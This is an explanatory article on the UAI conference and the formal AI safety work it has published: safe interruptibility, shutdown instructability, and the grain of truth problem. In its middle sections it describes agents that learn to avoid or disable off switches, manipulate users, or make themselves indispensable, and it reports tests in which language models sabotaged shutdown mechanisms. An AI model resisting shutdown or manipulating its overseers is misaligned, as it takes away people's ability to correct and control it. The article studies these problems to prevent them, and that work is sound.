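# The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) as a venue for AI safety research

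## What the conference is and how much safety work it publishes

The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) is a scientific meeting, held every year since 1985, about how machines can reason, learn and decide when they lack some of the facts. Most of its papers are about probability, including how to compute with it quickly, how to work out causes from data, and how to tell whether a prediction deserves much confidence.

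AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems under human control and prevent them from doing harm, is a small part of the programme, but UAI has published several of the field's more exact results. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) and *Human Control* (2023) deal with stopping a machine that might otherwise learn to resist. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) is about machines that have to predict other machines like themselves. Two papers from 2025, one with Yoshua Bengio as first author and the other with Michael Cohen, are about whether prediction can serve as a safeguard. All five papers consist largely of definitions and theorems, which suits the conference's history and its rules for reviewers.

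### A quarrel over probability

In the early 1980s the fashionable AI program was the expert system, which drew conclusions by chaining together "if this, then that" rules. Eric Horvitz had just started graduate school and was interested in reasoning under uncertainty. Horvitz (2012), in *Reflections about Judea Pearl and his Contributions*, recalled that the AI community regarded uncertainty as a nuisance and probability as "a foreign antigen". Many researchers saw probability as a throwback to number-crunching, irrelevant to the rich symbolic reasoning that people do.

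There was also a practical objection. According to Parsons (1994), in *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence*, mainstream opinion held that probabilistic methods needed too much computation and data for realistic applications. The size of a complete probability table supported this objection. A table for n yes-or-no facts has 2ⁿ entries, and since they must add up to one, someone has to supply 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. For thirty facts, that is more than a billion.

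The defenders of probability felt they were not getting a fair hearing, so they set up their own meeting. Accounts of how this happened differ. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of prediction, wrote that around 1984 a vote at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) declared probability irrelevant to AI, and that a protest group formed at once. The blog post *Funny AI history fact* (2007) quotes the passage. In a comment on the post, Tod Levitt, an early organiser of the meetings, wrote that John Lemmer and Peter Cheeseman spun the workshop out of AAAI in 1985. Neither Levitt nor Horvitz nor Parsons mentions a vote, so Solomonoff's account calls for some caution.

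The computer scientist Judea Pearl hosted the first meeting at the University of California, Los Angeles. *Proceedings of the First Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (1985)* (Kanal and Lemmer, 2013) dates it to 10–12 July 1985, and Horvitz also remembers July. The exact days are slightly uncertain because *AAAI Workshop on Uncertainty in AI, 1987* (Levitt, 1986), the call for the third workshop in Seattle, lists the same three days of July. Somebody may have copied one year's dates into the other's record.

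The meeting was then called the Workshop on Probability and Uncertainty in AI, and its papers were published as a book, *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence* (Kanal and Lemmer, 1986). The contributors disagreed about probability. ML Anthology indexes 37 papers from the meeting, including one by Lotfi Zadeh, the inventor of fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree. Zadeh's paper asks whether probability is sufficient for AI and is subtitled "A Negative View". The computer science bibliography dblp (*1st UAI 1985*) lists it next to a paper by Cheeseman, an advocate of probability.

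A way of drawing probabilities eventually answered the practical objection. Horvitz remembers Pearl chalking up "networks of belief" on a blackboard. These diagrams, now known as Bayesian networks, have a node for each fact and an arrow from each fact to those it directly affects. Pearl liked to illustrate them with burglar alarms and earthquakes. For five facts (a burglary, an earthquake, the alarm ringing, a radio report of the earthquake, and a call from a neighbour who hears the alarm), the complete table needs 31 numbers. The network needs only the probability of each fact given the facts that point to it, which takes ten numbers: one for the burglary, one for the earthquake, four for the alarm (which depends on both), two for the radio report and two for the call. The saving grows with the number of facts. Thirty facts with at most three arrows into each need at most 240 numbers, compared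 with about a billion for the table.

The networks also made models easier to change. Levitt explained in the same comment that a probabilistic program had previously been a "blackbox", a system of equations turned into one piece of code, which someone had to derive again after every small change. With a network, they could make a local change without deriving the whole system again. In *Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, Levitt reported that by 1988 the influence diagram, a related model that adds nodes for decisions and for what the decision-maker values, had become common ground among researchers. Even those working on fuzzy logic and other alternatives to probability had begun to use it. Interest had outgrown the workshop format, and Levitt announced a larger meeting for 1989.

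Parsons, who wrote as "a non-probabilist", said that by the end of the 1980s the two camps had decided to respect each other, though the probabilists seemed to think they had won. The meeting was still small. UAI 1993 drew 125 submissions and 151 people from 16 countries, and the programme had room for 56 papers. Probabilistic methods later became so common in AI that Horvitz joked in 2012 that a visitor from UAI 1985 who saw a present-day general AI conference would think UAI had become much bigger.

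The outcome of the quarrel mattered for safety research because researchers who describe belief with probabilities, and choice with probabilities plus values, already have most of the terms they need to ask what a powerful decision-maker would do if someone tried to switch it off.

### The association and its reviewers

The non-profit Association for Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (AUAI) runs the conference. Levitt dates the association's incorporation to 1988. A board of three directors, nominated and elected by the UAI Chairs' Council, oversees the association and the quality of the conference. The current directors are Thomas Richardson of the University of Washington (chair), Cassio de Campos (secretary) and Nevin Zhang (treasurer). Past directors include Cheeseman, Lemmer, Levitt and Horvitz. The community also has a mailing list for discussing any formalism for uncertainty and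 announcing papers and software.

North-Holland published the proceedings of the first six conferences as edited books, Morgan Kaufmann published them from 1991 to 2003, and AUAI then published them through its own press. Since 2020 they have appeared in *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* (PMLR), a series that also carries papers from other machine-learning conferences. The safety papers of 2016 were therefore published by AUAI Press, and those of 2023 and 2025 appeared in PMLR.

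*Call for Papers*, by the 2026 programme chairs Perković and Malinsky (2025), invited new theory, methods and applications, to be judged on technical correctness, novelty, clarity of writing and whether the paper backs up its claims convincingly. Review is double-blind. Submissions closed on 25 February, reviews went out on 23 April, about ten days of discussion followed, and authors had decisions by 1 June. The chairs encouraged authors to release code and data but did not require it.

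A paper made of definitions and theorems can do well under these rules without experiments. Suppose a paper defines what it means for a machine to be safe to interrupt and proves that a certain learning method has this property. A reviewer can establish correctness by checking the proof line by line. The proof also supports the paper's claim, and a new definition counts as novelty. Such a paper doesn't need a large model, a high benchmark score or a computing budget, so researchers can submit work on machines that do not exist yet.

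None of the four criteria covers whether a theorem's assumptions hold for any system that somebody will build. A correct, new and clearly written result about an agent with unlimited computing power meets all four, but an engineer may still have little use for it. The argument over UAI's safety papers is therefore mostly about their assumptions rather than their proofs.

### Counting the safety papers

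How much safety work UAI publishes depends on what counts as safety work. A reasonably strict criterion includes a paper only if its title or abstract presents one of two topics as its main subject. The first is the goals or oversight of agents (what a system acts to achieve, and whether people can check or stop it). The second is the safety of particular kinds of model, which includes the alignment of language models (training them to behave as people wish), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), safe reinforcement learning and the monitoring of models in use. This criterion excludes general work on calibration, privacy, fairness and robustness, although some of it is useful for safety.

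The 2025 proceedings (PMLR *Volume 286*) have about 229 papers, of which five, or roughly 2 per cent, are safety work. Two concern the oversight of agents: Bengio and colleagues' *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* and Cohen and colleagues' *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. The other three concern models, including *COS-DPO*, which is about fine-tuning for several objectives at once, and *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*.

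The next year's volume, PMLR's *Volume 337* (2026), is much larger, with about 330 papers. Judging by title, three concern agents and their goals: *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, about helping someone whose objectives one cannot observe; *Likelihood hacking in probabilistic program synthesis*; and *What Capable Agents Must Know*. The last is borderline, since a theorem about what a competent agent has to know bears on oversight only indirectly. About seven more papers concern models, for a total of about ten safety papers, or 3 per cent.

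Two abstracts in AUAI's *Accepted Papers* illustrate the model-side work. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts* addresses the common practice of pairing a language model with a second "guard" model, a combination too demanding to run on a phone. It transfers the guard's behaviour into a soft prompt, a short learned input that goes before the user's text and uses almost no extra memory. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, by Amir Asiaee, is closer to UAI's statistical traditions. Interpretability researchers often test an explanation of a model by altering the model's internal activity and seeing what changes, and they tend to report the result as one number. The paper provides confidence intervals that stay valid even if the experimenter watches the results come in and steers the test toward suspected failures. In trials on the small language model GPT-2, some apparent differences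 between methods had no statistical support.

These totals are approximate because titles are weak evidence of a paper's content, and another reader could easily add or remove a few papers. Including machine unlearning (making a model forget part of its training data), hidden backdoors and adversarial attacks would raise the share to about one paper in twenty in both years. No sensible definition would make the share large. Two volumes are also too few to show a trend. The count rose from five papers to ten, but the whole volume grew by more than 40 per cent that year, and the number on agents' goals and oversight went from two to three.

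### Amsterdam, August 2026

The 42nd conference was held in Amsterdam from 17 to 21 August 2026. AUAI's *Schedule* lists three keynotes, by Julia Stoyanovich on uncertainty in data preparation, Julie Josse on AI for clinical triage, and Lester Mackey on compressing uncertainty. The six sessions of talks covered reinforcement learning and dynamics; voting, choice and games; causality; uncertainty and calibration; Bayesian and probabilistic inference; and deep learning and language models. Those sessions had 24 papers, none of them among the ten safety papers, which were presented in the poster sessions. One of the tutorials was on interpretability, with applications in the natural sciences.

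The prizes also went to papers on other topics. The best paper, by Arefe Boushehrian and colleagues, uses instrumental variables (quantities that influence a treatment but affect the outcome only through it) to derive limits on how large a causal effect can be when the data do not determine it exactly. The runner-up, *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, is about dividing credit among the members of a group. An honourable mention went to a mathematical analysis of graph transformers, which are neural networks for data in the form of a network.

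AUAI's *Workshops* (2026) lists three workshops on the last day of UAI 2026: one on causality for decision making, the ninth on tractable probabilistic modelling, and the second Workshop on Safe AI. The first Workshop on Safe AI was part of UAI 2025, which ran from 21 to 25 July in Rio de Janeiro. SafeAI (2025) gives its venue as the Rio Othon Palace, the same hotel as the main conference. Its topics ranged very widely, from the hijacking of language-model agents to safety in healthcare and "SafeAI for Peace". SafeAI's *Call for Papers* (2025) invited full papers of up to eight pages or two-page abstracts of early or already published work.

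The second edition, SafeAI (2026), narrowed the subject to emphasize agentic AI, meaning systems that choose their own actions and pursue objectives over long periods. It called for work on reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designer wanted), human oversight and methods of auditing agents. Original papers could run to four pages, and authors could also submit papers that a leading conference had recently accepted. Reviewers at both editions knew the authors' names. Neither edition planned formal proceedings, so the workshop papers are not in the PMLR count and authors can still publish them elsewhere. This is convenient for a young line of research, but it also makes acceptance at the workshop a much weaker sign of quality than acceptance at the conference.

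The chairs in 2026 were Mykola Pechenizkiy of Eindhoven University of Technology, Christos Louizos of Qualcomm AI Research, Yali Du of King's College London, Eric Nalisnick of Johns Hopkins University and Emtiyaz Khan of the Japanese institute RIKEN. Alvaro Correia and Dharmesh Tailor, both of Qualcomm, led the discussion. Du (2026), in *[CFP] 2nd Safe AI workshop @ UAI 2026 Amsterdam* announced Yarin Gal of Oxford and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind as speakers. The community is small: Everitt also co-wrote *Human Control*, Louizos the soft-prompt paper, and Nalisnick the 2025 paper on monitoring risk violations.

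### Policies, rewards and beliefs

The formal safety papers share a few basic terms, which can be explained with the example of a robot that delivers mail in an office. Each day the robot takes either the left or the right corridor. It then receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome, which is 1 if the mail is on time and 0 if it is late. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing its next action based on what it has seen so far, such as "go left until the mail is late twice in a row, then go right". Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to learn a policy that collects as much reward as possible. A simple learner averages the rewards from each corridor and usually takes the one with the higher average, but occasionally tries the other in case the average is misleading.

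A Bayesian agent works from explicit hypotheses. Suppose the robot knows that the left corridor gets the mail there on time with probability 0.6. The right corridor is either clear, with a 0.9 chance of being on time, or congested, with a chance of 0.2, and the robot does not know which. Before any trial it gives each possibility a probability of one half. These starting probabilities are its prior. If it goes right and the mail is on time, it revises them by Bayes' rule, which weights each hypothesis by how well it predicted what happened:

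P(clear | on time) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82

The revised probabilities are called the posterior. If the mail had been late, the posterior probability of a clear corridor would have fallen to about 0.11. A Bayesian agent updates its prior this way and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the posterior, including future reward.

The words about later rewards matter. With one day remaining, the robot should take the left corridor, because the right one yields only 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 on average. With two days remaining, it should start on the right. Going left twice yields 1.2 on average. Going right first yields an average of 0.55 on the first day and 0.695 on the second, when the robot can stay if the mail was on time or switch if it was late, for a total of 1.245. The calculation already includes the value of information, so the robot explores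 without a separate rule for curiosity.

The robot can't learn the truth if the truth isn't among its hypotheses. If the right corridor is clear except on Fridays, for example, both hypotheses are false, and updating won't fix that. AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, avoids this problem with a prior that covers every computable environment, meaning every world whose behaviour a computer program could generate. The prior favours simple worlds. An environment ν receives a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, so a world with a ten-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that needs twenty bits. The idea of weighting hypotheses by program length goes back to Solomonoff.

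Nobody can run AIXI, because no program can compute K(ν) for every environment and the agent would have to consider infinitely many worlds before each move. Theorists use it as a model of a learner with enough hypotheses and computing power, so that any remaining failure must have another cause. UAI still publishes work in this tradition, such as *A Model-Free Universal AI* by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee in the 2026 PMLR volume. "Universal AI" is Hutter's name for the theory to which AIXI belongs.

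## Stopping an agent without teaching it to resist

A machine that learns from reward can learn to avoid its own off switch, even if nobody intends it to. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, illustrated the problem with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching matters more, so it brings more reward. But it often rains, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot gets no reward for those trips, so it comes to expect less from going out and may settle for sorting, even though its owners only wanted to keep it dry. A more capable robot might discover that it gets more reward if it disables its off switch. Deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's experience would create a different problem, because the robot would then learn as if it never rained.

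Newspapers described the work as Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) called this misleading in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, because the technical challenge is training an agent that does not learn to avoid the kill switch, not installing the switch.

### Imposing a policy on the agent

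Orseau and Armstrong began by taking the interruption out of the world that the agent is learning about. In their construction, the button temporarily replaces the agent's policy with another one. The agent's record then looks as if it had decided to stop by itself. An agent with the ordinary policy π behaves according to

INT(π) = θ·I·π_INT + (1 − θ·I)·π

Here π_INT is the interruption policy, such as "stand still" or "step back from the cliff". I is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on what has happened so far. In the simplest case it is 1 if someone has pressed the button and 0 if not. The factor θ is the probability that the agent complies once the button is down. If θ is 0.9, the agent then follows π_INT nine times in ten and π otherwise. Both I and θ are part of the agent's design, and neither describes how often people press the button.

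The button has to fail sometimes while the agent is learning, so θ has to stay below 1. If θ were 1 and someone pressed the button every time the robot reached the loading door, the robot would never try anything else there, so it could not find out what its other actions were worth. But θ also has to tend to 1, because people need a button they can rely on.

The two demands limit how fast θ can rise. One workable schedule is θ = 1 − 1/√n in a state the agent has visited n times, provided the agent also chooses a random action with probability 1/√n. Compliance reaches 90 per cent after 100 visits and 99 per cent after 10,000. The chance that a visit includes a random action without an interruption is at least 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent never stops exploring. If the chance of non-compliance shrank as 1/n instead, the corresponding sum could be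 finite, and exploration might end too soon.

### Defining success

The standard of success is asymptotic optimality, which means that over time an agent's expected future reward approaches the best attainable from its current situation. The comparison starts from that situation because the agent may have made mistakes it can't undo, and it would be unfair to compare it with one that never made them. The strong version requires the gap to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the average gap over time, so it allows lapses as long as they become rare.

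An agent's base policy π is safely interruptible if, as people keep interrupting the agent, the reward π would collect from each point on without further interruption approaches the best attainable. For any choice of I and π_INT, this must hold under some schedule of θ that tends to 1. Repeated interruptions then do not, in the long run, change what the agent learns to do when left alone.

Orseau and Armstrong use a world with two states to show how an agent can fail. The agent values a reward half as much for each step it has to wait. In the first state, action a earns 1 and leads to the second state, while action b earns 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is. In the second state, a earns 1 again, but an interruption there forces the agent to take b, which earns nothing.

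Without interruptions, the best policy is always to take a, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If θ is at least 0.5, the first step still earns 1. The second earns at most 0.5 on average and counts half, so it adds at most 0.25. All later steps together add at most 0.5, so the policy is worth at most 1.75. Always taking b in the first state is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is more.

An agent that counts interruptions as part of the task therefore prefers the loop and never enters the state where people can stop it. If the interruptions ended, it would still collect 1.8 instead of 2 forever, so it isn't safely interruptible even in the weak sense.

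### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the discounted future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step they move one entry of the table towards a target, made up of the reward r just received and the discounted value of the next state s′:

Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

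Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

The discount γ is 0.5 in the example. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn the value of the best policy while following a different one. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the policy it is following, including the effects of interruptions.

Suppose both algorithms start with the correct values for the world without interruptions. In the second state, a is worth 2 and b is worth 1 (nothing now, then half of 2). The agent moves there from the first state and earns 1, then someone interrupts it. Q-learning's target for the move is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because it uses the value of the best action whether or not the agent took it. Sarsa uses the value of the action taken, b, so its target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If half the visits end in an interruption, Sarsa's targets average 1.75, and the 0.9 loop soon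 looks better than the move.

Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with a small change. Their version, Safe-Sarsa, updates using an action drawn from the base policy instead of the one the interruption imposed. They proved that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are both safely interruptible in the strong sense. The proof assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, as well as bounded rewards, suitable learning rates and endless exploration.

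Those are strong conditions, so they also considered an ideal agent for a much larger class of worlds. AIXI without extra exploration is not asymptotically optimal even in the weak sense, so they instead adapted an agent designed by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter. This agent has a list of all computable environments that are deterministic, meaning free of chance. It acts optimally for the first one that fits everything it has seen, and occasionally makes a burst of random moves. Interruptions disrupt many of these bursts, but enough remain intact for the agent to rule out any false environment that keeps leading it to lose reward.

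The resulting agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense, with θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1) at step t. Orseau and Armstrong had to make the bursts more frequent to get this schedule. At the original frequency, θ would have had to rise more slowly, and compliance after a million steps would have been about 62 per cent instead of 93 per cent. They offered the theorem as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down.

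### What the theorems assume

All of this assumes that the designer has given the agent a correct reward function, but in practice people often stop an agent because its reward is wrong. Suppose an office mail robot earns reward for speed and keeps running over people's feet. Stopping it prevents injuries for the moment, but a safely interruptible robot learns nothing from the stop and will later set off again at the same speed, so someone still has to change the reward.

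People want a red button mainly for irreversible actions, but the guarantee for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, in an environment where it can always return to earlier states. The guarantee also holds only in the limit, so it doesn't measure how far interruptions distort behaviour in the first thousand or million steps.

Some early readers worried that the agent would learn a biased picture of the world if θ, and so its compliance, rose too quickly, but that the button would be unsafe if θ rose too slowly. The reply was that the definition requires the agent to converge to optimal behaviour. To do that it must explore, so θ cannot be 1 from the start. Whether θ can grow faster is one of the paper's open questions.

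In June 2016, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described interruptibility as an attempt to formalise one piece of corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without improperly influencing its overseer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, raised a more basic objection in *Interruptibility* (2017). He thought this piece left out the hardest cases, because the method only changes what happens after an actual interruption. A sufficiently intelligent agent could foresee a shutdown it had never experienced and realise that it must keep running to achieve its goal. If it knew about the code that made it interruptible, it would have no reason to want to keep that code.

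The theorem about the ideal agent doesn't answer this objection. That agent does plan ahead, but it plans as if it will always carry out its own plans, and the mechanism that overrides them is by definition outside the world it models. A real robot with a camera, however, can see its off switch. Other readers imagined an agent that learns about off switches from the internet and attacks its makers in case they have installed one it can't find. One reply conceded that the method assumes an agent with full knowledge of its switch, but added that an agent ready to kill on such a suspicion badly needs an off switch.

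Ignoring future interruptions can be the wrong behaviour. If a robot's owners switch it off at two every morning, they want it to put down what it is carrying first. Orseau and Armstrong suggested that such scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution.

### Two cars and a gridworld

When several agents learn together, interrupting one can affect what the others learn. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. The cars earn reward for speed and lose some for driving too close to the vehicle ahead. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, even though nobody has ever interrupted it, and Adam can no longer slow down safely when it snows.

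An agent in a group has no single best policy, because the value of its actions depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore left optimality out of their definition of dynamic safe interruptibility. It requires that the agents keep exploring, and that the probability of interruption, θ, does not affect how an agent updates its values from a given state and action. Agents that observe everyone's actions meet the second condition if they use an update rule like Q-learning's.

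Agents that see only their own actions fail even in a simple game. Two players each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if they match. Suppose the second player currently favours 1, picks at random a fifth of the time, and must play 1 when interrupted. Without interruptions, the first player earns a reward in 10 per cent of the rounds in which it plays 0. If the second player is interrupted nine times in ten, this falls to 1 per cent, and the first player can't tell why. The solution is to signal every interruption to all the agents and have them discard those steps. Discarding them is harmless because, in this model, an interruption depends on the situation and the chosen actions but not on how the step turns out.

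Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested the single-agent theory on a small grid in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. To reach its goal, the agent had to pass through a cell where, half the time, an interruption held it until the episode ended. The agent could disable the interruption by taking a detour to press a button. The researchers trained two then-current learning algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicted.

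Rainbow's success depended on the program recording the action the agent actually took. When an interruption changed the agent's "left" to "up", the program had to record "up". If it had recorded "left", Rainbow would have learned that moving left often fails, and would again have treated the interruption as part of its environment.

### Shutdown instructability

Safe interruptibility doesn't cover an agent that talks its user out of pressing the button, or one that stops but leaves a copy running elsewhere. Nate Soares and colleagues had addressed such cases in 2015 with an informal definition of corrigibility. They wanted an agent that tolerates or assists attempts to correct it and does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also tend to repair or report broken safety measures, and any new agents it creates should be corrigible too. Carey and Everitt formalized a version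 of this definition in *Human Control* (2023).

Their running example is a chatbot rewarded in training for keeping people talking. The bot acts, for instance by steering the conversation. The user then requests shutdown (H = 0) or does not. The bot responds, and S = 0 if it and any agents it has created have shut down. U is the user's resulting utility, with 0 as neutral. A policy is shutdown instructable if it satisfies three conditions, called obedience, vigilance and caution.

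Obedience means that a request for shutdown always leads to shutdown, or P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" extends this to requests that the user would not ordinarily make. The agent's policy must also ensure with probability 1 that the user is vigilant, meaning that they request shutdown whenever the information they have implies that stopping has higher expected utility than continuing. Caution means that shutting the agent down would leave the user with an expected utility of at least 0. Without it, an agent could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant user would not stop it.

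Together the conditions guarantee that the user's expected utility is at least 0. Whenever stopping would be better, the vigilant user asks the agent to stop, and the obedient agent does. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The policy therefore does at least as well on average as always shutting down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0.

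Shutdown instructability is only about behaviour and its consequences, while the definition by Soares and colleagues is partly about what an agent attempts. This makes shutdown instructability easier to test, but it allows some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating its user into giving it more computing power. A vigilant user could still want the agent to continue.

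A shutdown-aligned agent, by contrast, stops whenever stopping would be better for the user, whether or not the user asks. All shutdown-instructable policies are shutdown aligned, but the reverse is false. For example, the chatbot could manipulate its user into giving the wrong instruction and then do the opposite. It would shut down at the right times, but if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the same behaviour would have an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

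This chatbot lacks non-obstruction, a property proposed by Alexander Turner. A non-obstructive policy serves the user at least as well as shutdown would, even if the user's values and resulting requests changed. Carey and Everitt proved that a policy is non-obstructive under all changes that preserve vigilance exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance. Such a policy need not be cautious, so an agent that follows it can still make itself indispensable.

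### What the algorithms require

Utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in 2010, gives the agent a compensating reward if a shutdown request comes, so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing the request. Carey and Everitt class interruptibility as a variant of it. They found that utility indifference yields only a weak form of shutdown instructability, in which the agent obeys the requests that actually arise. Even this requires assuming that the agent leaves its user vigilant and remains able to shut down, that the instructions to shut down and to continue are both always possible, and that shutdown never leaves the user below the neutral level.

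Causal indifference makes the agent plan both for a shutdown request and for no request, as though its actions could not affect which one occurs. This gives it a reason to stay ready for shutdown and to avoid creating agents that it can't stop. The method still assumes that indifference leaves the user vigilant. In one counterexample, manipulating the user happens to benefit the agent for other reasons. Agents with causal indifference and agents with utility indifference both choose manipulation, and under utility indifference the user's expected utility is −1/4.

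In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an agent tries to work out what the user wants and provide it. The agent is shutdown aligned if it knows the user's values and everything the user has observed, controls its own shutdown, and has a user who never requests shutdown needlessly. But wrong beliefs about the user can lead to a bad outcome. For example, an agent might manipulate the user because it believes this shifts their answers predictably, then correct for the shift. If the answers never shifted, the agent chooses the wrong option and gets an expected utility of −2/3, whereas an honest, obedient agent would have achieved 2/3.

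Carey and Everitt propose a new algorithm that maximises a reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution as strict constraints. It works by construction, as long as some policy satisfies all three. But vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the user's true utility function, and a designer who had that function could tell the agent to maximise it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this, and treat the definition as a target for methods that need less knowledge, such as having AI advisers debate a plan or penalising large and irreversible effects. Obedience also requires a definition of shutdown, which is hard to give for a system that runs an electricity network or has passed its work to other agents.

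Recent tests show that language models do not reliably comply with shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports over 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97 per cent of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports 63,000 tests on seven models, with non-compliance of up to 11.7 per cent, including cases where the agent had already verified that the request was genuine.

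## Agents that reason about other agents like themselves

AIXI can learn any world that a computer program could generate, but no program can run AIXI, so its hypotheses don't include a world with a second AIXI. Any two learners that try to predict each other face a similar difficulty. One learner's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects the first to do. Each must include a reasoner like itself among its possible opponents.

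Game theorists usually stop this regress by assuming a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, a player who deviates alone can gain at most a small amount ε. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) that players can also approach equilibrium by learning. Their players repeat one game forever, know their own pay-offs and see each other's moves. Each is a Bayesian agent with a prior over the policies the others might follow. If every prior gives positive probability (a "grain of truth") to the policies the others really follow, the players learn to predict one another and their play comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium.

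The theorem is useful only if some reasonable prior meets this condition. A player that learns and responds well is also following a policy, and the other players' priors have to cover that policy. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses of Bayesian agents whose priors range over that class.

### Why tit-for-tat breaks a small class

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other player earns 0. The example uses a class of policies that cooperate until a fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The class also includes a policy that never defects first.

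A player who expects an opponent from this class only has to decide when to stop cooperating. After the first defection the opponent will defect forever, and the best reply is to defect too. So the best response has the form "cooperate until round t" whatever the player's prior, and is therefore also in the class. For example, a patient player who is sure the opponent will first defect in round 10 should defect in round 9. Two Bayesian players of this kind either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever, and both outcomes are equilibria.

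If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, it no longer contains its own best responses. Suppose a player thinks the opponent is 90 per cent likely to defect always, and otherwise almost certainly plays tit-for-tat. Defecting in the first round earns about 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 on average, against 0.3 for cooperating. Defecting lowers later earnings by at most about 0.3 on average, because only tit-for-tat retaliates, and only once if the player then cooperates. If the opponent cooperated in the first round, a patient player should cooperate from then on, earning nothing in the second round and 3 in every later round. No policy in the enlarged class defects once and then cooperates.

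MIRI's announcement of the result, *New paper* (2016), gives a similar example and explains why adding the missing policy doesn't help. The best response to the longer list is usually missing from that list too, and the same problem recurs with each addition. Leike and Marcus Hutter had studied a related problem in *On the Computability of AIXI* at UAI 2015. A Bayesian agent usually needs more computing power than anything in the environments it considers, so those environments can't contain agents as powerful as itself.

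### The liar program

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. An agent with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program, but it can't predict another agent that also has one, because the second agent could work out what the first expects of it and do the opposite.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, proposed a device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult it. A query consists of a program T, an input x and a threshold p, and asks whether T, given x, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. T may toss coins. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

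- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers 0.

In all other cases the oracle may answer either way, or at random. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5, but it may give either answer for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.5.

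This freedom resolves the liar paradox. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. Suppose the oracle answers 1 with probability q, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below one half, the first condition requires the oracle to always answer 1, which is a contradiction. If q is above one half, the second condition requires it to always answer 0, which is also a contradiction. If q is exactly one half, neither condition applies. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query 0 or 1 with equal probability.

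### Approximating the oracle

The 2015 proof showed that reflective oracles exist but not how to find one. Leike and colleagues supplied a search procedure. It lists all possible queries and, at stage k, keeps a table of approximate answers to the first k of them, each a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. To check the table, it runs the programs in those queries for k steps. If the table violates neither condition, the search adds the next query and makes the answers more precise. If no extension works, it backtracks. Each table has only finitely many extensions, so the search returns to any given stage finitely many times, and each answer eventually stops changing.

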